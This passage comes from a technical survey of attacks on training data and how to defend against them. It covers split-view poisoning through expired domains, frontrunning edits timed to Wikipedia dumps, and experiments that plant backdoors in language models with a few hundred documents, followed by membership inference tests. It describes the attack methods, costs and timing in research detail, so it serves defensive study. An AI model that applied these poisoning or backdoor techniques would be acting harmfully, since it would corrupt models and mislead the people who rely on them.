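- At least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

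For Conceptual Captions 3M, these rules reduced 2,401 IP addresses to 64. The order of the requests was further evidence that these were dataset downloads. Conceptual 12M lists its URLs in random order, and most of the downloaders requested them in exactly that order, which a crawler following links would be unlikely to do.

During six months of logging, which began in August 2022, the researchers identified over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

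The true number of exposed downloads may be higher. The 90 per cent test could miss people who spread a download over several internet addresses or wanted only part of a dataset. Partial downloads matter most for the largest lists, because people often use them as a source for smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics. But we can't tell from the logs how many of the downloads led to a trained model.

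### What 1,000 replaced images did

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether replacing images without changing their captions would affect a model's behaviour. They altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, so it may associate a picture with apples if that picture appears with many captions that mention them.

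The first part of the experiment aimed to make the model misidentify particular pictures. The researchers chose ten ImageNet categories and an unrelated picture for each. For each category, they found 1,000 captions that mentioned it and belonged to images on buyable domains, then replaced all 1,000 images with the chosen picture. After training, they used the model to classify each picture into one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The model put six of the ten pictures in the planted category.

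The second part aimed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4's safety filter block harmless images. The filter blocks an image if its CLIP embedding is too close to those of certain sexual concepts. The researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's labels marked as unsafe. The paper's main text gives a success rate above 90 per cent, while an appendix gives 90 per cent, or nine of the ten pictures. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could get harmful images past the filter.

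The domains for each of the two parts would have cost no more than $1,000. The 1,000 images replaced for a single target are 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, or about one in 400,000. To save money, the researchers trained one model with all twenty targets in it, so up to 20,000 images were replaced, about 0.005 per cent of the dataset. The results don't show whether replacing only 1,000 images would have worked as well.

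The success rates are also imprecise. Even if the ten attempts had been independent, six successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, and these attempts shared a single model. Training made 32 passes through the dataset, so the model processed each replacement repeatedly. The experiment, as described, also didn't include deduplication, which would probably have removed many of the 1,000 copies of one picture. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions, but weaker evidence about how often the attack would succeed against a developer who cleans the data first.

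### The search for real attacks

The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

The researchers compared current images with the originals on every domain that hosted more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to the squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image. A stricter comparison by hash added two more, but their owners had let the registrations lapse, then regained them and re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, so many domains hosted at least one changed image that the researchers examined a sample of a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that appeared malicious.

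The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. Their search covered two of the ten datasets on a few dates, so it could have missed a small attack or one reversed before they looked.

The search also shows that a changed hash alone is weak evidence of poisoning, since the researchers found no poisoning among the many changed images in Conceptual Captions 3M. A checker with limited time could start with changed images on domains that have new owners. This would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

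### Checking each image's hash

The defence that Carlini and colleagues recommend is to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image alongside its URL. If *h* is the published hash and *x′* is the file that a later downloader receives, the download program keeps the file only if

H(*x′*) = *h*

To pass this check, the new owner of a domain would need a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as the original, which nobody can feasibly produce. The check detects any change to the file, whether the attacker bought the domain, broke into the website or altered the traffic.

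The hash check depends on two conditions. First, the dataset's maker has to compute the hash from the image they originally saw. If an attacker took over the domain before then, the published hash would match the attacker's image, which is why hashes added to existing lists years later call for caution. Second, the downloader has to receive the genuine list, since anyone who can edit it can change the hashes too. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the URLs, captions and hashes in a public log, similar to the logs that browsers use to check website certificates, so that a compromised maker couldn't give different lists to different people unnoticed.

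Perceptual hashes would keep many of the harmless images that a strict check discards, but they are less secure. With SHA-256, a small change to a file produces an unrelated hash, so an attacker can't tell whether one attempt is closer to the target than another. A perceptual hash has to change gradually to tolerate resizing and recompression, so an attacker can adjust an image step by step towards the hash they need. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on several perceptual hashes.

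*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) applies the term "split-view" to PDF files in which the text on the page differs from the text that a program extracts. A person and a model can then receive different words from the same file, and a file hash cannot detect the difference. A corpus that includes text from PDFs therefore needs hashes of both the files and the extracted text, and somebody has to compare that text with the visible pages.

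### Why published hashes went unchecked

Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes of their images, but neither had an official download program. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular unofficial scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig script required users to run a second script. Most people who downloaded these datasets probably never checked the hashes.

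After the researchers' warning, the makers of all the other datasets in the table except VGG Face and COYO-700M added SHA-256 hashes. VGG Face still had no hashes, and COYO-700M had only perceptual ones. But Carlini and colleagues noted in a reply to reviewers that three new datasets had come out without hashes even after the paper appeared online.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no flaw in the checks themselves. Carlini and colleagues agreed with the premise but replied that the checks had been missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. They also acknowledged that LAION made its hashes optional because many people would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

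The choice of whether to check hashes now lies mainly with users of *img2dataset*, which made about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' server. Version 1.47.0 computes the SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads and saves it with the image's other details, but compares it with the published hash only if the user turns on a separate setting. The instructions recommend the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe" and warn that some of the rejected images are still good.

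The example command in those instructions uses MD5. An MD5 check would still stop someone who buys a domain after the dataset's maker publishes the hashes, but not someone who controlled the image from the start and prepared two files with the same MD5 hash.

If a developer kept the saved hashes but skipped the comparison, an outsider could still compare them with the published hashes after training and list every image that differed, without needing the images. The outsider can't confirm that the saved hashes describe the training images, because by default *img2dataset* resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps only the resized version, whose hash is different. A second hash taken after resizing, as recommended in the previous section, would make that check possible.

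### What government agencies advise

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency. It names split-view poisoning as a viable threat from attackers with few resources and gives LAION-2B and COYO-700M as examples of vulnerable datasets. It estimates that buying enough control for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

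The agencies divide the work of preventing it between the people who make datasets and those who use them:

| Who | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|
| Dataset makers, at publication | Attach a cryptographic hash to every item, and certify as far as possible that the dataset contains nothing malicious |
| Dataset makers, afterwards | Download the data again from time to time, and remove or flag anything that has changed |
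| Downloaders | Check every hash during the download and discard whatever doesn't match |
| Organisations using someone else's dataset or model | Consider requiring a formal certificate that it is free from known compromised data |

Carlini and colleagues proposed hashing every item and checking the hash on download as a defence. It also helps if the dataset's maker downloads the items repeatedly, because this can reveal an attack that individual users would miss. But when the maker removes an item, anyone checking a model trained on the old list still needs that list and its hashes.

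Certificates are weaker protection because a developer who has never compared a hash can truthfully certify that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. A certificate would be more informative if it also listed the hashes the developer had checked and the share of items that failed.

The guidance also gives more general advice on protecting data after download. NSA and its partners recommend signing datasets and every later revision with signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. They also suggest storing the data in a signed database that allows additions but not silent changes, and stopping a training run if the database fails its check. These recommendations are not legally binding, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, so a volunteer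 group that publishes image lists might never read them.

The agencies point out that data crawled from the open web has no trusted original view from which to compute a hash. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for instance by keeping an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that can't examine such data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist.

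Poisoning through expired domains affects most language-model corpora, including Dolma, because they draw heavily on web crawls. A saved crawl prevents split-view poisoning after the crawl, since everyone who uses the archive gets the same bytes, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who bought an expired domain before the crawler arrived.

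## Frontrunning poisoning of scheduled snapshots

Frontrunning poisoning is an attack that places a malicious edit on a website just before a scheduled snapshot. If anyone can edit the site, the attacker does not need to own it, and the edit only has to last until the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues described the attack in the same paper as split-view poisoning, with Wikipedia as the main example.

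Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead offers regular copies of its text, called dumps. A dataset that includes Wikipedia therefore contains its articles as they stood in one dump. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but if the dump program has already copied the article, the vandalism stays in the dump and can pass into any corpus built from it.

### Why the timing was predictable

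In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, produced dumps of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of ID number. A full run took nearly a day, so a dump could miss an edit to one article but include a later edit to another. The programs copied articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed each time, and Wikimedia published the progress of each run. The time an article was copied in one dump was therefore a good predictor of when it would be copied in the next.

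Carlini and colleagues measured this without editing Wikipedia. They compared its public edit history with the edits in each dump to narrow down when the program had copied each article. Their estimates for past dumps were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes.

They also measured how long bad edits last, using edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by words that editors commonly use in their comments when reverting, and assumed each reversion undid the edit immediately before it.

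| Time since the edit | Share of later-reverted edits still in place, approximately |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 35% |
| 1 hour | 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

### The share of articles at risk

A malicious edit fails if it comes too late, after the program has copied the article, or too early, so that somebody reverts it before the program arrives. The researchers estimated the share of articles for which neither happens:

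share = (1/*N*) × Σ *L*ᵢ × (1 − *r*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of articles. *L*ᵢ is 1 if the edit to article *i* comes before the earliest time the program could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. *r*ᵢ is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the latest time the program could have copied the article.

Suppose there are four articles and the edits to two of them come too late for the snapshot. If the other two edits have a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of being reverted before the snapshot, the expected share of articles poisoned in it is (0.5 + 0.1) / 4, or 15 per cent.

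For English Wikipedia the result was 6.5 per cent, much lower than the 32 per cent of reversions that take over an hour. This is partly because the formula is designed to underestimate the attacker's chances. It counts an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time the article could have been copied, and as reverted if somebody undid it before the latest possible time, although the program copied each article only once.

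Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The estimate includes only one attempt per article, but a real attacker could try again after a reversion. If a reversion undid vandalism from several edits earlier, the method made the vandalism look more recent than it was. The timing data also leave out malicious edits that nobody reverted.

Other choices make the estimate too high. Carlini and colleagues chose the best timing with hindsight, though they thought an attacker could come close by studying more past dumps. Their formula also ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast one user can edit and its bans on abusive addresses. They expected these to keep any real attack well below 6.5 per cent. The figure is more useful as an estimate of how often a single well-timed edit would succeed than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone could poison.

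The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so it is easier to predict when the program will copy each article. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may reflect poor measurement rather than better protection, because infrequent edits make it hard to tell when the program copied an article. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, an early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

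### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the program will reach a particular one. An attacker would then have to keep the malicious text in place for the whole run. If moderators take an average time Δ to remove vandalism and the run lasts for a time *T*, the share of articles protected is

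1 − Δ/*T*

With an average of 2.5 hours and a run of 24 hours, this protects about 89.5 per cent of articles.

That leaves 10.5 per cent exposed. The random order isn't really worse than the existing one, whose estimate of 6.5 per cent includes pessimistic assumptions about timing that the simpler formula omits, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure the benefit of the defence. The 2.5-hour average also looks too low. If 10 per cent of reversions take more than a day and 32 per cent take more than an hour, the average must be at least 2.6 hours and is probably much longer, which would reduce the protection. An attacker with several accounts could reduce it further by restoring the edit each time somebody removed it.

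The second defence is to hold each snapshot back before release and apply the corrections moderators make in the meantime. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Only trusted moderators' corrections should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

A delay deals with the problem more directly because it gives moderators time to act on every article, but somebody still has to notice the edit. An attacker could choose an article that few people watch, an edition with few moderators, or a change that looks reasonable to a human reader but affects a model.

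### How Wikimedia produces its exports in 2026

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its export system for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), a record on Phabricator, Wikimedia's engineering tracker, lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and switching off the old XML exports.

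The new system starts from a table of the current text of every page on every Wikimedia wiki, which a program updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The export jobs use this table and a similar one with the full edit history. They are scheduled for the 1st of each month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records Wikimedia's decision in January 2026 to publish the new exports and end the mid-month runs. Users discovered the change when the run due on 20 January didn't start. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now recommends the new exports and describes the old XML dumps as deprecated. One old file, "pages-articles", is still produced regularly. It contains articles without talk pages or old revisions.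 When a user pointed out that the new system had no equivalent, an engineer replied that there was no plan to remove the file.

Wikimedia appears to have adopted neither defence, since none of these records mentions a random order or a waiting period for moderators' corrections. The new system does have quality checks, but an accurate copy of a vandalised article would pass them all. One Wikimedia Phabricator task describes a job that looks for revisions the table has missed or recorded wrongly, and another discusses targets for completeness, correctness and freshness. The freshness target discourages delays in adding new edits to the table, but Wikimedia could still meet it by updating the table promptly and delaying only the public export.

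The 6.5 per cent estimate is for the 2022 process and may not apply to exports from the new table. Monthly publication gives an attacker half as many chances a year, but the date is still public, and each export stays the latest for longer.

Developers can also avoid the public schedule by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers bulk downloads that customers can refresh when they choose. A free account allows one fresh snapshot a month. An outsider would find it harder to guess when a developer will take the snapshot. But other people may be unable to get the same text later, so the developer has to keep and publish the copy to make verification possible.

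### A valid hash for a poisoned snapshot

The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), the program writes each wiki's list of hashes only after that wiki's export succeeds, so the presence of the list also shows that the set of files is complete.

If an export contains a malicious edit, its hashes are computed from the poisoned text, so every downloader gets that text and the hashes match. The hashes protect the data's integrity from then on but provide no evidence of its quality. A hash of the original image exposes split-view poisoning because the attacker replaces the image after it is hashed, but hashes can't expose frontrunning because the text is poisoned before the export is hashed.

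Users of a snapshot can still look for poison afterwards, because Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits. They could compare each article with its later history and flag any revision that an editor reverted within the next few days. This is the delayed-release defence, applied by the user instead of Wikimedia, and it works on snapshots that are years old. A corpus developer can make the check much easier by keeping each article's revision number. If the developer replaces a flagged article with an earlier revision, the manifest should record the replacement, because the article will no longer match Wikimedia's export. The method would flag many harmless disagreements between editors, and it can't find a malicious edit that nobody reverted.

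### Common Crawl

Most of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, where moderation offers much less help. Wikipedia's editors watch for bad changes, and its history records them, but no one does this for the web as a whole. A page's owner can change it completely between two crawls for ordinary reasons, so a large change is weak evidence of tampering. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any list of trusted websites would be ad hoc.

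Neither timing defence works as well here. Crawling in random order would make it harder to exploit a brief edit to somebody else's site, but an attacker who owns a site can leave the text up until the crawler comes. A waiting period would help little without a moderator to correct the text before it is collected.

The researchers, like the security agencies in the previous section, suggest relying on agreement between websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This works poorly for ordinary prose because most original articles appear on only one site, and a filter that required several copies would discard them. Dolma's filters also delete repeated paragraphs, so the developer would have to count the copies before applying those filters.

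### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of poisoned training data or the number of poisoned documents. Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needed as a percentage, which implies that a larger corpus is safer because the attacker must poison more documents.

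They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

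The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output. An increase of more than 50 meant a noticeable loss of quality. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

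The team then resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint, with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then had fewer updates to learn the behaviour from. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been arranged. If a checker finds suspicious documents, a data-order manifest can therefore help them judge how much influence those documents still have.

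In a corpus the size of Dolma, 250 documents are about one in 17 million. Dolma has 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 6.5 per cent of them would be about 400,000. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the number would still exceed 250. However, an attacker who made one attempt per article at a 6.5 per cent success rate would have to edit about 3,800 articles to poison 250, and editors might well notice so many similar edits.

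Souly and colleagues cite a calculation that poisoning 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma. That figure is too high for the version described in the Dolma paper, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only about 0.14 per cent of the tokens. For that version, the figure is about 0.009 per cent, or roughly 280 million tokens, which is still more than 600 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contained.

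Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish or switch language, which are simple behaviours, and don't know whether a more complex one would need more documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make such a model leak data. The training runs were also short by current standards. The 13-billion-parameter model processed about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for Olmo 3 7B.

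Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that the effect of poisoning doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments with gibberish and with a switch to French, using web text similar to OLMo's. The relationship between the amount of poison and its effect changed with model size and during training, so a fixed threshold of 250 documents may not hold for every run.

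*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text planted in public web discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. Without poison, a model with 65 million parameters favoured the chosen entity 55.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 58.3 per cent with poison at 0.001 per cent of training tokens, and to 73.9 per cent at 0.1 per cent. At the highest dose, fine-tuning the models to follow instructions left about 40 per cent of the shift in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Even the lowest dose would be about 31 million tokens in a corpus the size of Dolma, over 70 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

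## Testing whether a single document was trained on

Hashes and manifests only describe files, so a checker still has to trust the developer that those files went into the model. Membership inference is a statistical test, run on the model itself, of whether a given text was in its training data. It works because a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the text through the model and compute the probability of each token.

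### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. A low loss suggests that the text is a member, meaning that it was in the training data. But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it, such as a standard copyright notice. One correction is to subtract the loss of a second model, called the reference model:

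reference score = loss(tested model) − loss(reference model)

The difference between the two models' losses on a text depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they give it, because losses are logarithms of those probabilities. Other methods divide a model's loss by the text's size when compressed with zlib, or compare it with the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text, called neighbours.

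Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a score called Min-K%, which needs no reference model. They reasoned that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, while training text contains fewer of them. The score averages only the least likely *k* per cent of tokens:

Min-K% = (1/*E*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁), over the *E* least likely tokens

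They found that *k* = 20 worked best. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to an invented sentence of ten tokens:

| Token | The | baker | sold | eleven | purple | loaves | before | noon | on | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Natural log | −1.61 | −3.91 | −2.30 | −4.61 | −6.91 | −1.61 | −3.00 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −1.61 |

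The loss is 28.77 / 10, or 2.88. If a reference model has a loss of 3.10, the reference score is −0.22, so the tested model assigns the whole sentence about nine times the probability that the reference model does. The two least likely tokens are "purple" and "eleven", so the Min-K% score is (−6.91 − 4.61) / 2, or −5.76.

If training on the sentence raises the probability of "purple" to 0.03 and changes nothing else, the loss falls by only 0.34, but the Min-K% score rises by 1.50, to −4.26. This focus on rare words also causes mistakes. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words.

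### What an AUC of 0.55 means

A checker turns a score into a verdict by choosing a threshold and flagging every text beyond it as a member. The true positive rate is the share of members the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises the results over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like training data than a randomly chosen non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

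The table shows what different AUCs mean for a single document at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The calculation assumes the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUC | Members flagged | Chance that a flagged text is a member, if half of all candidates are | The same, if one in ten are | Chance that an unflagged text is a member, if half of all candidates are |
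|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7% | 59% | 14% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 94% | 63% | 21% |

With an AUC of 0.55, the test flags about 71 of every 1,000 members and 50 of every 1,000 non-members. If a document is as likely as not to be in the training data, a positive result raises the chance that it is to 59 per cent. If only one candidate in ten is a member, about six out of seven positive results would be false.

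### The results on Pythia

Shi and colleagues reported much better results. They built a test set, WikiMIA, from 394 Wikipedia event pages written before 2017, which many models had trained on, and 394 created after the start of 2023, which those models could not have trained on. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. When tested on GPT-3 with extracts from books, it reached 0.88.

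Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran a fairer test. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. The Pile's makers had divided it into a training set and a test set, so the researchers could draw members and non-members from the same sources and the same period. They tried five methods on extracts of up to 200 words. These are the AUCs for the largest model, in the version trained on the Pile without near-duplicates:

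| Source of text | Loss | Reference model | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 |

No method reached 0.6 for any model on any source except GitHub code. Larger models were slightly easier to test, but on the Pile as a whole the best method's score rose only from 0.511 at 160 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion.

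One of the three reasons Duan and colleagues give for these weak results is the amount of training data. When they tested successive checkpoints, the AUC rose in the first few thousand steps and then gradually fell as the models processed more text. Another reason is that developers usually train on most documents only once. In another family of models, trained for different numbers of passes, the AUC rose steadily with each extra pass.

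The third reason is that members and non-members share a lot of text. On average, 41 per cent of the seven-word sequences in PubMed Central papers from the test set also appeared in the Pile's training set. The figure for GitHub was 77 per cent. When the researchers kept only non-members with an overlap of 20 per cent or less, the AUC of Min-K% on PubMed Central rose from 0.512 to 0.792. It rose because they had removed the non-members that most resembled the training data, not because the method had improved. They advise against building test sets this way.

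The tests can also miss text that is almost identical to a training document. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each of a set of training documents, or members, with a random token and scored the result by its loss. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of non-members as training data, the test flagged none of the altered members. An author whose manuscript differs from the crawled copy by one misprint could therefore get a misleading result. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because a lightly edited member may no longer match the training text, while a non-member may contain long passages of it.

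### Tests that detected dates

Dates explain most of the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile test set. Duan and colleagues showed this by keeping the same models and Wikipedia members but taking the non-members from articles created in August 2023 or later. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the reference method rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Newer articles mention new people, events and terms, so a model trained before 2021 predicts them less accurately than older articles, including older articles it was not trained on.

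Some programs can separate members from non-members without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes such programs for eight published test sets, and they beat the best reported membership test on every one. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent on WikiMIA, a program that looked for the latest date mentioned in each text flagged 52.3 per cent of members, and a classifier that counted words flagged 94.7 per cent. The best reported membership test, which used a language model, flagged 43.2 per cent.

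Attempts to remove the bias didn't fully succeed. One test set compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a deadline that month. Das and colleagues flagged 2.7 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent by looking for words typical of the February papers, while the best membership test flagged 2.5 per cent. Both figures are low, so this test set was much fairer than WikiMIA, but the membership tests no longer worked on it.

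These results show that the earlier tests' scores can't separate memorisation from a document's age, though the tests may still have detected some memorisation. Researchers still use the same data. *Gap-K%* (2026) introduces another score based on token probabilities and evaluates it on WikiMIA and on the Pile test set from Duan and colleagues.

### Stronger tests with many reference models

The methods in the table use little compute, so their failure could mean either that better methods are needed or that the models retain too little trace of single documents. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* using the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which needs much more compute.

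To test one document with LiRA, a checker trains many reference models in the same way as the tested model, some on data that includes the document and some on data that doesn't. The checker records each model's loss on the document, fits one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, and computes

likelihood ratio = *p*(loss | in) / *p*(loss | out)

where the loss is that of the tested model. Suppose the "in" models have an average loss of 2.48 on a document and the "out" models 2.52, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the tested model's loss is 2.46, the ratio is about 1.9, which is weak evidence that it trained on the document. Unlike a fixed threshold on the loss, this takes account of how difficult each document is.

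The researchers trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4, a web corpus. For each experiment, they took a pool of documents and trained every model on a random half of it, so that members and non-members differed only by chance. They used 128 reference models for each test because using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent.

LiRA worked better than guessing, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 for models trained in a typical way, with one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter. For the largest of these models, it was 0.553. Repeating the training data made detection much easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its dataset, but 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half as much data. For a model with 140 million parameters, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. In corpora such as Dolma 3,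 the web pages that Ai2 repeated may therefore be easier to detect than the rest.

LiRA's results for individual documents were also unstable. For many documents in the training data, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of identifying them correctly, and retraining the models with a different random seed could change the answer. Even among the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in its training data.

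Hayes and colleagues gave LiRA favourable conditions, including full knowledge of how the tested model was trained. An outsider could have similar knowledge of an OLMo model but probably couldn't afford the reference models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost of one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, so 128 reference models of that size would cost about $350 million. A variant called RMIA needs far fewer reference models, but Hayes and colleagues found it less effective than LiRA for pretrained language models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to using such methods routinely.

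*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly finds that, for models trained to avoid overfitting, the share of candidates LiRA flags as members that really are members drops from nearly all to much less when members are a small minority of the candidates. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank documents by risk rather than to identify a few as certain members. A checker with limited time could use the ranking to decide which documents to examine by other means.

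### Tests that use only the model's output

Commercial developers often don't let users see token probabilities, so Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested models using only the text they generate in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They gave a model the first half of a document, usually sampled 50 continuations, and compared each one with the real second half. One of their scores is coverage, the share of the real second half made up of word sequences that also appear in the continuation, ignoring sequences below a minimum length. If the closest continuation covers 12 of the second half's 100 tokens, the score is 0.12.

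On WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA that still separates the groups by date, coverage had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4. On a harder version that compares each article's 2016 text with its text from 2024 or later, the AUC fell to 0.57. Wording shared by the old and new texts may explain some of the drop, but the drop suggests that the higher AUC depended heavily on differences in topic.

They also tested two OLMo models released in July 2024, using 1,800 texts divided equally between members and non-members.

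| Model | Coverage | Loss | Reference model | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.54 | 0.47 | not tested | 0.45 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

An AUC of 0.47 means that the OLMo models predicted their own training documents slightly worse than the others. With 900 texts in each group, chance would usually produce a figure within about 0.03 of 0.5, so the Min-K% results in particular suggest that the groups differed in some way besides membership. Hallinan and colleagues took the members from Dolma 1.7 but the non-members from a separate evaluation set based on Dolma 1.5. This difference could also have produced the 0.54 for coverage, which makes that small success doubtful.

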